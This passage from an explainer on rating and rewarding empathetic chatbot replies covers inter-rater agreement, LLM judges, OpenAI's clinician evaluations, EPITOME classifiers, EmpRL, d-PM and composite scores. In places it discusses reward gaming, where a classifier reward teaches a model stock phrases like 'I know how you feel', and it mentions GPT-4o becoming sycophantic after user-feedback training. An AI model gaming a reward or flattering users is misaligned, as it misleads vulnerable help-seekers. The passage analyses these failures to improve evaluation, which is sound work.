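| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| κ | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In batch 2, each rater calls 90% of the responses acceptable, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Each rater flags ten responses as unacceptable, but they agree on only five. Those flags matter most to a developer who wants to remove harmful replies.

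In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report that the majority view of their experts matched an LLM judge's in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a κ of 0.667. These two numbers imply chance agreement of about 50%, as in batch 1.

Kappa does not correct for easy material, however. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs. Eighty are as easy as A against D, and the raters agree on all of them. The other 20 are as close as A against B, and the raters choose at random, so they agree on about 10. They therefore agree on about 90 pairs in total, which gives a κ of about 0.80 if the better response is equally likely to come first or second. On the 20 hard pairs alone, κ is about zero. The two therapists' 87% agreement on PsyCoPref has this weakness, because the researchers had already removed the close pairs.

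Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) reports 99.0% agreement on which conversations in a health benchmark concerned mental health. Raters are unlikely to agree that often on whether a reply to one of those conversations was good, which is much harder to judge.

### How well do language models judge empathy?

Kumar and colleagues compared experts, crowdworkers and language models on 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, and each dataset came with its own framework, or set of questions for raters:

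- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, on empathy, relevance and fluency.
- EPITOME has three, on whether the reply expresses warmth, explores the person's experience, and communicates an understanding of it.
- Perceived Empathy has nine. Most of them ask how the reply would make the person feel, for example understood or accepted.
- Lend an Ear has six. Three concern good listening, and three concern unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself, and dismissing the person's emotions.

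The three experts also co-wrote the paper. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They specialized in supportive communication and were not practicing clinicians. Each expert answered all 21 questions, giving 1,050 ratings in total. Each conversation had between one and 11 crowd raters. The main set of model ratings came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had performed similarly.

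The researchers used a weighted κ, which penalises disagreements by the square of their size. On a five-point scale, a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. Across the 21 questions, the median κ was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the models as almost as good as human experts. The results for individual questions are less even:

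| What raters judged | Typical pair of experts | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Encourages the person to say more (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Gives practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Would make the person feel understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Expresses warmth or concern (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Communicates understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
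| Shows empathy (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Dismisses emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Raters agree most about things they can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less about whether a reply shows understanding. The experts also had trouble distinguishing similar feelings. Their answers to eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions overlapped so much that the researchers consider many of the questions redundant.

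The comparison favours Gemini in two ways. The researchers compared Gemini's ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's, but compared the experts with each other in pairs. This probably explains why Gemini reached 0.59 on communicating understanding when a typical pair of experts reached only 0.29. Gemini's prompt also included three examples with expert scores from each dataset, which showed it how experts scored similar conversations. Calling Gemini "almost as good as an expert" is therefore a little generous. The use of a median doesn't explain Gemini's large lead over the crowd, though, because the researchers compared the crowd with the same median.

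The κ of 0.17 for dismissing emotions is more worrying. A judge that misses dismissal could let through replies like D, or gentler versions that are harder to spot. With only 50 conversations, a few disagreements can change κ a lot if dismissal is rare, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, a developer should test a judge on this question separately before trusting its overall score.

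Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", four crowdworkers variously labelled it validating, encouraging, understanding and dismissive.

If a crowdworker generously adds one point to every response, weighted κ falls but the ranking stays the same. Mistaking dismissal for validation, however, can reverse the ranking. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, found that participants reliably recognised replies meeting the experts' criteria as more expressive of empathy. This is some evidence that ordinary people can rank replies when the differences are clear, so crowdworkers may be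 better at producing preference pairs than their κ of 0.33 suggests.

### OpenAI's clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes clinicians' work on ChatGPT. The company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to desired and undesired behaviour in three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. Outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions and policies. OpenAI then used the guides to train the model and measure its progress.

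More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal responses, analysed or rated the model's responses, or gave general advice. OpenAI does not say whether their ratings became preference pairs. For the evaluation, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious situations and judged whether each was desirable. OpenAI also ran automated tests, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that language models graded them.

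| Area | Clinicians: drop in undesired responses, October GPT-5 against GPT-4o | Automated score, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis and mania | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The automated gains look much larger. On psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell by about 90% in the automated grading and by 39% in the clinicians' ratings. The two columns have different starting models, so comparing them can't establish that the automated graders were too lenient. OpenAI also built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. This puts the August model at a disadvantage, and another model would probably have scored somewhat better even without special training. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, where it estimates that responses falling short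 of its guides became 65% to 80% less common.

The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. κ would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they had called half the responses undesirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they had called only a fifth undesirable. OpenAI reports relative reductions without the underlying rates, so readers can't tell which range is closer to the true value. Clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply to someone in serious trouble was acceptable, so a model trained on one clinician's ratings would sometimes learn to give replies that another would reject.

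OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, trained the model towards it, chose the tests and published the results. It also has a good deal at stake, since a court in California has brought together several mental health-related cases involving ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The figures are a developer's account of its own product, though this doesn't make them wrong.

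OpenAI's later work gives raters and models more context from the conversation. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Clinicians advised on when the system should write these notes and how long it should consider them. In OpenAI's internal tests of suicide and self-harm cases, safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across separate ones. A rater who saw only the last message in such a case could easily label the wrong reply as better. By August, more than 260 mental health experts had worked with the company, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026).

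In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented an open test that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* describes how it works. Two specialists independently write criteria for each of 1,215 synthetic conversations, and a third reviews the criteria. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, based on its clinical importance. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, then applies the criteria to the responses. This saves clinicians' time because one set of criteria can be used to grade any number of responses. However, any disagreement between the specialists has to be reduced to a single set of points before grading starts. The tested models still had difficulty asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation was.

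Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. It found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with less clear-cut requests, such as creative writing about suicide. The work was independent, but Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulated users more realistic.

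Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, had 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors write 718 dialogues to test 25 models. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported that the models were good at spotting distress but often failed to direct people to help. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* reports that this failure occurred in about 35% of the dialogues and that the models often stopped at an empathetic reply. Raters asked only about empathy might have rated many of those replies highly.

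### What majority voting does to a divided panel

Developers often collect several labels for a pair of responses and keep the majority's choice. This works well when disagreement comes from carelessness. If each rater has an 80% chance of picking the better response, a majority of five raters picks it 94% of the time.

Majority voting works badly when people want different things, because larger panels leave less of the minority's preference in the data. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. If each label comes from one randomly chosen rater, about 60% of the labels favour A. That rises to about 68% if each label is the majority vote of five raters, and to about 98% with 101 raters.

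Training then exaggerates the difference, even when the labels accurately record a 60–40 split. With single-rater labels, the Bradley-Terry model scores A 0.41 points higher than B. With β at 0.1, a model that fully reached the optimum would multiply its original odds of writing A instead of B by about 58. Using the majority vote of five raters makes the exaggeration far worse, raising the gap to 0.77 points and the multiplier to about 2,100.

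Voting also doesn't correct errors that most raters share. Kumar and colleagues averaged the crowd's ratings, but the averages still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. If most crowdworkers mistake a platitude for comfort, adding more crowdworkers only makes the mistake look more certain. A developer can instead keep every vote, use a preference model such as d-PM that accounts for disagreement, or at least check whether the same people are in the minority each time, since raters who keep dissenting probably have a consistent reason.

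### What the instructions teach

Two of the frameworks that Kumar and colleagues used treat advice in opposite ways: Perceived Empathy counts practical advice as a form of support, while Lend an Ear counts unsolicited advice as a fault. Experts agreed well on both questions, with a typical κ of 0.77 and 0.69 respectively, so they could reliably identify advice in a response. Whether that advice raises or lowers the response's rank depends on which framework the developer chose. A model trained on Lend an Ear scores would learn to hold back suggestions, and a high κ would not show that some help-seekers wanted them.

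OpenAI's guides also reflect choices about how a model should behave. In one sample conversation, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to the good things people provide, and asks what makes talking to it easier. Some users would find this caring, while others would feel gently told off. OpenAI wants the model to respond this way because it has decided a chatbot should support people's other relationships. That seems sensible, but user ratings alone might have led to a different decision.

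Culture can also affect how raters rank responses. B suggests bereavement leave, which may seem naive to a rater whose country doesn't provide it. Raters may also differ on whether a stranger should ask about someone's grief at all. Kumar and colleagues used only English conversations and three experts from American universities, so good agreement among those experts doesn't show that experts elsewhere would agree. OpenAI has recruited clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. But if it combines their views into one guide, whoever writes the guide still decides which view the model learns when the clinicians disagree.

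### Experts or help-seekers?

Experts have a stronger claim than users to rank responses when a mistake could be dangerous. A person having a delusion is badly placed to judge whether a reply should confirm it, and a person thinking about suicide may resent being given a helpline number that they need. For MentalHealthBench, OpenAI consulted 44 adults from 16 countries who had used AI for emotional or mental health support, but only about conversations that were not acute. According to Diario TI, the researchers concluded that users' views could complement clinical guidance but not replace it.

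For everyday distress, the case for asking help-seekers to rate replies is much stronger than current practice suggests. On the Perceived Empathy questions, raters guess how a reply would make its recipient feel. The recipients in that dataset had also rated the replies, so Kumar and colleagues could compare the guesses with the recipients' own ratings on six of the nine questions. The experts' median κ with the recipients was 0.11, barely better than chance, while the crowd's was 0.33.

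The researchers suggest that crowdworkers and recipients may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would create agreement without shared insight. That could explain the crowd's advantage, but the experts still predicted recipients' reports poorly, and even the crowd's 0.33 is low. Asking recipients whether a reply made them feel understood is better than relying on either group's ratings.

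A reasonable arrangement would let clinicians rule out unsafe replies and let help-seekers choose among the rest. Disagreement among help-seekers would then often reflect their different needs, so developers should record who preferred what instead of averaging their preferences. A and B would both pass most clinicians' checks, and the person whose father died can judge better than a panel which reply feels better that evening.

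## How can a pre-trained classifier score candidate responses?

Even an LLM judge becomes expensive when it has to score hundreds of thousands of responses. A cheaper substitute is an empathy classifier, a model trained to rate how strongly a response shows a given kind of empathy. After training on a few thousand labelled examples, it can score any number of new responses.

### From two texts to three probabilities

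Most of these classifiers start from a small language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which learned about language by filling in missing words. The developer adds a final layer that takes the model's representation of the message and the reply and outputs one raw score, z, for each possible label. If the labels are absent, weak and strong, a formula called softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

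P(strong) = e^z(strong) / [e^z(absent) + e^z(weak) + e^z(strong)]

Suppose a warmth classifier gives response A raw scores of 0.5 for absent, 1.0 for weak and 2.5 for strong. These scores convert to probabilities of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. If a human labeller marked A as strong, the loss for this example is −ln 0.74, or 0.30.

To rank responses, the developer needs a single number for each. If absent counts as 0, weak as 1 and strong as 2, the average weighted by probability is 0.16 + 2 × 0.74 = 1.64. This average can separate two responses that would both get the label "strong", but a higher average may reflect the classifier's confidence rather than the response's intensity. A plain "I'm so sorry" can outscore a warmer reply in unusual words because the training data contained many sentences like the plain one.

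A classifier, unlike a reward model, learns from labels on single responses, so its scores can show that all the candidates for a message are cold.

### Four uses for the score

The simplest use is filtering out training examples whose replies score below a threshold. Each mistake removes a good example or keeps a bad one, but a large dataset can remain useful despite many such mistakes. A developer can also score several candidate replies to the same message and turn the ranking into preference pairs. These pairs depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't change if the classifier scores every candidate too high by the same amount.

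At run time, a classifier can replace the reward model in best-of-n selection, where the help-seeker receives any bad reply it selects. It can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. That is the riskiest use, because training can make a flaw that starts in one reply in a hundred much more common if the classifier rewards it.

### Three ways to show empathy

Much of the work on scoring empathy in text uses EPITOME, one of the four frameworks in Kumar and colleagues' study. The scheme comes from Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. It divides empathy into three mechanisms and rates each as absent, weak or strong. The examples below all answer the message "I am about to have an anxiety attack":

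| Mechanism | What the reply does | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | Communicates an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | Asks about feelings or experiences the person hasn't mentioned | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

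Adding the three levels gives a total from 0 to 6. Response A, which offers sympathy, acknowledges the pain and asks a specific question, would probably score 5 or 6. Response C would get one point for "it will all work out" and perhaps no others.

Replies that only give advice or facts score 0 on all three mechanisms, as do abusive replies. B earns its points from "I'm sorry for your loss". Without that sentence, it would score 0, the same as D, although B suggests bereavement leave and D tells a grieving person to keep busy. The scheme measures only expressed empathy, so a low total doesn't mean a reply is unhelpful.

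The labels came from eight crowdworkers, whom Sharma and colleagues trained through phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. They labelled 10,143 pairs of messages and replies, of which 7,062 came from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and the rest from 55 mental health forums on Reddit. Their agreement averaged a κ of 0.69. The experts in Kumar and colleagues' study agreed far less on EPITOME's question about communicating understanding. The two studies used different conversations and different versions of κ, but the gap suggests that practice with a labelling scheme may improve agreement more than general expertise does.

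### Why 84% accuracy can mean nothing

The labels for the Reddit pairs are very uneven:

| Mechanism | Absent | Weak | Strong | Share absent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Emotional reaction | 2,034 | 899 | 148 | 66% |
| Interpretation | 1,645 | 115 | 1,321 | 53% |
| Exploration | 2,600 | 104 | 377 | 84% |

A program that always answered "absent" for exploration would be right 84% of the time, so researchers also report macro-F1. For each level, F1 combines the share of the classifier's answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the three levels' F1 scores, with rare levels counting as much as common ones. Always answering "absent" gets an F1 of about 0.91 on that level and 0 on the other two, for a macro-F1 of about 0.30.

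On exploration, a classifier that always answered "absent" would score 85.6% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.31, because 85.6% of the test labels are absent. Sharma and colleagues' classifier reached 92.6% and 0.73. Two older neural networks that they tested for comparison both scored exactly 85.6% and 0.31, so they had apparently learned nothing about exploration despite their respectable-looking accuracy.

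Interpretation was harder to classify, with 84.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.63, probably in part because weak interpretations were rare. The whole Reddit set had only 115 of them, and a fifth of the data was held out for testing, so the test set had only about 23.

The researchers also examined the classifier's errors. It sometimes missed a brief "Sorry to hear that!" in front of a lot of instructions. B is written this way, so it could lose the only points it deserves. The classifier sometimes rated "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation, although the phrase shows no understanding of anyone in particular, and it mistook offers to talk for questions about feelings.

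Some evidence suggests that the scores are related to what people value. Sharma and colleagues ran the classifier on 235,000 TalkLife interactions and found that strong empathy was associated with 45% more likes from the person seeking support. However, responses with strong exploration received 44% fewer likes and 47% more replies than those with none. Training on likes would therefore teach a model to drop the question at the end of A, while training on EPITOME totals would teach it to ask one.

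### Stock phrases in the wrong conversation

A good classifier would have to use the message as well as the response to it. "I'm so sorry about your dad" is kind to someone who is grieving, but would confuse someone whose father has just won a prize. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, tested whether Sharma and colleagues' classifier takes the message into account.

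They first built a simpler program that uses only the reply, not the message it answers. It compares each sentence of the reply with phrases that the crowdworkers had highlighted as empathic, and predicts a level from the closest matches. On the Reddit pairs, this program was more accurate than the original classifier on all three mechanisms. Its macro-F1 was about the same on interpretation but lower on emotional reactions (0.60 against 0.74) and exploration (0.61 against 0.73), so it was worse at recognising the rarer levels. Even so, a program that doesn't use the message shouldn't perform this close to the original classifier.

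The researchers then inserted a stock phrase into a reply in each of 1,000 casual conversations and 1,000 technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. The original classifier found an emotional reaction in more than 99% of the replies in both sets when they contained phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I feel you", and an interpretation in 99% when they contained "I feel the same way".

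It also found exploration in at least 97% of replies after questions such as "What happened?" This is less concerning than sympathy for a casual remark, because EPITOME gives "What happened?" as an example of weak exploration, and the question is sensible to ask someone with a broken computer.

Sharma and colleagues' own results had also shown that the classifier learned mostly how empathic replies are worded. When they trained a version on replies alone, its accuracy on the Reddit pairs fell by less than one percentage point on every mechanism, although macro-F1 on exploration dropped from 0.73 to 0.65.

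A classifier can rank candidates fairly well by wording if they are all sensible answers to the same message, but using its scores as a reward could teach a model to open every reply with "I know how you feel". Lee and colleagues point out that researchers have used EPITOME classifiers both to build dialogue systems and to evaluate them. One system they cite is PARTNER, from 2021, in which Sharma and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make online support conversations more empathic. Lee and colleagues recommend testing classifiers on pairs such as "I got promoted!" followed by "That's terrible, I'm sorry."

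### EmpRL: matching a person's level of empathy

In *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024), Ma, Zhang and colleagues used classifiers of this kind as a reward. To build their system, EmpRL, they first fine-tuned T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on the human replies in EmpatheticDialogues. They then trained a classifier for each of the three mechanisms on the Reddit pairs. Like the original, each classifier encodes the message and the reply separately, then uses attention to let the representation of the reply draw on relevant parts of the message. The classifiers therefore have access to the context, but so did the one that Lee and colleagues tested.

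(Ma and colleagues count 3,084 Reddit pairs instead of 3,081, and their table swaps the figures for interpretation and exploration, so interpretation appears to be the mechanism that is 84% absent. If only the names are swapped, the results are unaffected, because EmpRL treats the three mechanisms identically.)

During reinforcement learning, T5 writes a reply to a message from the dataset. The classifiers find the most likely level of each mechanism in the human reply to that message, and then calculate how much probability they would give the same levels in T5's reply. Writing these three probabilities as p₁, p₂ and p₃, the reward is:

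reward = e^−(−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − ln p₃) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Suppose the human reply has a strong emotional reaction, a weak interpretation and no exploration. If the classifiers estimate that T5's reply matches those levels with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36.

The reward is therefore highest when the model matches the level of empathy in the human reply, and showing more empathy can lower it. If T5 added a thoughtful question, the probability of "no exploration" might fall from 0.9 to 0.1, and the reward from 0.36 to 0.04. In one of the researchers' examples, someone complains about a neighbour with an aggressive dog, and the human reply suggests starting a petition to kick the neighbour out. Under EPITOME's rules, that is pure advice, so the best-scoring reply would show no empathy.

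Matching stops a model from continually raising its reward by adding more sympathy, which it could do if the reward were the EPITOME total. But the quality of the target depends on the people who wrote the dataset, and the raters in the EmPO study preferred a general-purpose model's replies to those in the style of EmpatheticDialogues.

Ma and colleagues also subtract a KL penalty with β set to 0.2. The empathy reward is at most 1, so any reply more than about 150 times as likely as it was under the fine-tuned T5 gets a negative total, however well it matches. Without the penalty, the text became less fluent so quickly that they reported results after 600 training steps instead of the usual 1,600.

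| System | Match with human empathy levels (Emp-F1) | Human rating for empathy, 1 to 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| T5, supervised fine-tuning only | 65.7 | not rated |
| EmpRL | 69.4 | 3.73 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 67.7 | 3.20 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted with two examples | 64.8 | 4.19 |

The first column shows that training improved the scores it was meant to improve. Those scores come from the same classifiers that supplied the reward, so they can't show whether the replies became more empathic in any other sense. The human ratings can't show this either, because the raters never saw replies from the fine-tuned T5. EmpRL's lead over Llama 3 could come from the reward or from other differences between the two systems.

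The table also gives a reason to doubt that matching human empathy levels is the right goal. GPT-3.5 matched them least well but received the highest rating for empathy. In direct comparisons, the raters preferred GPT-3.5's reply to EmpRL's in 44 cases out of 100 and EmpRL's in 10, with the rest tied. The raters were three graduate students from the researchers' group, who didn't know which system had written which reply. Their agreement on the 1-to-5 ratings was only fair, but the preference for GPT-3.5 is too large to be noise.

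### Rewarding the person's next feeling

A classifier can also predict how the help-seeker will react. In *HappyBot*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to read a message and a reply and predict whether the person's next message would be positive or negative. They used this prediction, called sentiment look-ahead, as the reward for a small dialogue model. Another classifier had produced the sentiment labels, and BERT's predictions matched them about 71% of the time.

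For comparison, the researchers trained a second model, rewarding it for positive sentiment in its own replies. When someone described freezing before a roller coaster ride, that model wrote, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" The look-ahead model wrote, "Oh wow! I bet you were scared." Crowdworkers rated replies in 50 conversations for empathy on a scale from 1 to 5. The look-ahead model averaged 3.33, compared with 3.18 for the second model and 3.01 for the same model without reinforcement learning. The human replies scored 3.65.

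Predicting the help-seeker's reaction is closer to what a supporter cares about than scoring the wording of a reply, but a positive next message is often a poor goal in emotional support. C might well get a grateful "thank you, you're right!", while A's question might lead the help-seeker to describe the worst moment of the funeral. The look-ahead reward would score C higher, even if the person needs to talk about the funeral.

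### d-PM: learning from raters who disagree

EPITOME's training data give one label per mechanism, but experts often disagree about a reply. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to use that disagreement in *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*. They trained their preference model, d-PM, on about 17,000 supporters' replies, each labelled by two to four experts in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change.

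The experts labelled what each reply does, using 15 categories. The researchers then classed 11 categories as acceptable, including support, affirmation, questions and giving information. They classed the other four as unacceptable: advising without permission, confronting, directing and warning. B advises without permission, so it would probably count as unacceptable, while C's "You deserve so much better" looks like affirmation. The unacceptable group includes a warning not to stop taking medication without talking to a doctor, although no expert had said it was a bad reply.

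The experts gave different labels to 35% of the replies. Suppose two of three experts choose an acceptable category for a reply. A majority vote records it as simply acceptable, and a soft label records 0.67. d-PM treats the three experts as a small sample of everyone who might judge the reply, and adjusts their answer using the model's own prediction. For each of the two classes, it calculates:

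experts' share × model's prediction / model's average prediction over all replies

It then rescales the two results so they add to 1. Say the model, a version of BERT, gives this reply a 0.9 chance of being acceptable and the average reply a 0.8 chance. The result for acceptable is 0.67 × 0.9 / 0.8 = 0.75, and the result for unacceptable is 0.33 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.17. After rescaling, the target for acceptable is 0.82.

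The target rose because the model rated this reply as more acceptable than most. If the prediction had equaled the average, the target would have stayed at 0.67. Adjusting the target this way makes sense if similar replies contain evidence about what a larger panel would think. But a model that is confident for a bad reason could erase a real disagreement.

Wang and colleagues used d-PM to improve models already trained on ESConv. Each model wrote ten candidates for a message, d-PM scored them by their probability of being acceptable, and the scores determined the ranking. Ten candidates make 45 pairs. The loss for each pair is:

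loss = max(0, P(lower) − P(higher) + λ × difference in rank)

Here P is the logarithm of the model's probability of writing the response, adjusted for length, and λ sets the size of the margin. Suppose λ is 0.05, and the candidates ranked first and fourth have values of −1.2 and −1.0. The worse candidate has the higher value, so the loss is the gap of 0.2 plus the margin of 0.15, or 0.35. Once the better candidate is ahead by 0.15, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect, whereas the DPO loss never reaches zero. A second term trains the model to keep reproducing the human replies.

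This loss uses only the candidates' ranks. If d-PM scored ten nearly identical candidates between 0.90 and 0.91, training would still try to separate the first from the last by the full margin. This may be why results improved and then got worse as the researchers raised the number of candidates from 5 to 20. They attribute the decline to extra candidates that barely differ from one another. The PsyCoPref researchers discarded close pairs of this kind.

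For the human evaluation, annotators imagined themselves as the help-seeker and rated replies from 1 to 5. They also estimated how many people would find each reply helpful, from 1 (almost nobody) to 5 (almost everybody).

| Labels used to train the preference model | Overall quality | Comforting | Suggestions | How many people it would help |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 2.598 | 2.562 | 2.918 | 2.693 |
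| Majority vote | 2.598 | 2.572 | 2.880 | 2.763 |
| Soft labels | 2.568 | 2.557 | 2.905 | 2.747 |
| d-PM | 2.637 | 2.587 | 2.952 | 2.783 |

d-PM comes first in every column, but its lead is tiny. The gain in overall quality, 0.039 points, is what would happen if one rating in 26 went up by a single point. All four models also stay below 3, the middle of the scale, for overall quality. The method seems a slightly better way to use divided labels than voting, but a help-seeker would be unlikely to notice the difference.

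### What has replaced these classifiers

EmpRL and d-PM are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the recent projects described earlier use an LLM judge where Ma and Wang used a small classifier. Some researchers call such a judge a generative reward model, because it writes its assessment and score as text. A developer can make an LLM judge measure something new just by changing the prompt, while a classifier needs thousands of new labels. LLM judges can also do well on EPITOME's questions, as Gemini did on warmth and understanding in Kumar and colleagues' tests.

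Another change is to learn from users' own ratings. Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, started with 672 conversations in which people told an AI assistant about matters ranging from distressing situations to writing tasks. Participants rated how much empathy they wanted before each conversation and how much they perceived afterwards. They wanted far more empathy for a personal crisis than for learning a new skill. An EPITOME total can't capture this difference because the scheme doesn't record what the person wanted.

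The researchers trained a scoring model on these ratings by adding a small network to an existing reward model. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the participants' ratings, so they accounted for only about 18% of the variation between conversations. That is weak for a tool meant to stand in for users, though users' ratings are the right thing to predict.

Shayegani and colleagues then trained "empathetic expert adapters", small sets of extra weights that change how a language model responds, one for each of four groups of tasks. Two of the researchers decided what kind of empathy suited each group, GPT-4o rewrote the assistant's replies to fit, and the adapters learned to imitate the rewritten replies. In distressing, social and personal situations, the average score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 0.27 to 0.87 out of 1. Prompt instructions without training raised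 it to 0.66.

These scores came from reward models trained to rate GPT-4o's empathetic rewrites above the original replies. The adapters were trained to imitate the same kind of rewrite, so high scores were almost guaranteed. The researchers also report that the adapters closed 73% of the gap between the empathy people wanted and the empathy they got, but they used the scoring model with the 0.43 correlation to predict the level of empathy after training. The improvement was smaller, from 0.42 to 0.71, when GPT-4o acted as a separate judge, and it applied the same definitions of empathy.

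### Peer support is not chatbot support

EPITOME's labels are for short posts by untrained volunteers, whose replies on TalkLife averaged 1.09 out of 6. A current chatbot can easily include sympathy, a paraphrase and a question in every reply. A classifier that learned to separate replies like "Days end, tomorrow is a fresh start" from kinder ones may be of little use for ranking candidates that would all score 5 or 6.

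Some of the labels also mean something different when a machine writes the reply. EPITOME counts a description of a similar experience as a strong interpretation, and gives the example of a supporter who also has anxiety attacks. This can be a great comfort from another person, but it is false when a language model says it, and a classifier trained on these labels would still reward it. EmpRL answered the complaint about the neighbour with "We all have trouble with our neighbors."

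None of the three mechanisms measures whether a reply is correct or safe. For example, one PsyCoPref client feared that relatives were poisoning their food. The reply "It must be terrifying that your family is trying to kill you" would probably count as a strong interpretation, although it confirms what may be a delusion. "Please see a doctor today" would score 0 because it is pure advice. Similarly, d-PM would class this advice as directing and mark it unacceptable.

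Scoring models trained on user ratings may also fail to detect factual errors. In one of Shayegani and colleagues' examples, a person with cancer asks how a type of immunotherapy works. The researchers favour the adapter's reply because it keeps encouraging the person, telling them not to worry and that they are doing an amazing job. Their scores measure how well a reply fits the intended pattern of empathy, so an error in the medical explanation might not affect the score. A developer who wants accurate, safe and warm replies has to measure each quality separately and decide how much it should count.

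## How are several scores combined into one?

Nobody can rank a warm but risky reply against a cool but safe one without deciding how much each quality counts. Developers usually build that decision into a composite score, one number computed from several. *DVAO* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning with several rewards, describes a weighted sum as the usual practice:

composite = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ... + wₙsₙ

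Each s is the response's score on one quality, and each w is the weight of that quality. The weights add up to 1, so the composite is a weighted average.

### What the weights leave out

The list of qualities matters as much as the weights. PsyCoPref gives its seven principles equal weight, so each counts for about 14% of the total. Zhang and colleagues describe three of the seven (self-exploration, autonomy and sensitivity to the stage of change) as parts of a client-centred approach. Together these count for 43%, while avoiding harmful content counts for 14%. Splitting one quality into three principles gives it three times the weight of any other principle, even if nobody thinks it matters three times as much.

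Adding a principle dilutes the others. An eighth would cut the weight of each of the original seven to 12.5%. OpenAI gave this kind of dilution as one reason GPT-4o became sycophantic in 2025, after the company added a signal from user feedback to the model's training.

The range of each score also matters. Suppose a developer adds an EPITOME total, which runs from 0 to 6, to a safety score, which runs from 0 to 1, with equal weight. If a reply gains two points of expressed empathy but goes from completely safe to completely unsafe, its combined score still rises.

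A quality can affect the ranking only if the candidates differ on it, so putting both scores on the same scale doesn't solve the problem. In an invented example with three of the replies to the message about the father, an LLM judge scores each reply several times from 1 to 5, and the developer averages the results. The developer gives harmlessness a weight of 0.6 and warmth a weight of 0.4.

| Reply | Harmlessness | Warmth | Composite | Composite after adjusting for spread |
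|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.74 | 0.43 |
| B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.48 | −0.63 |

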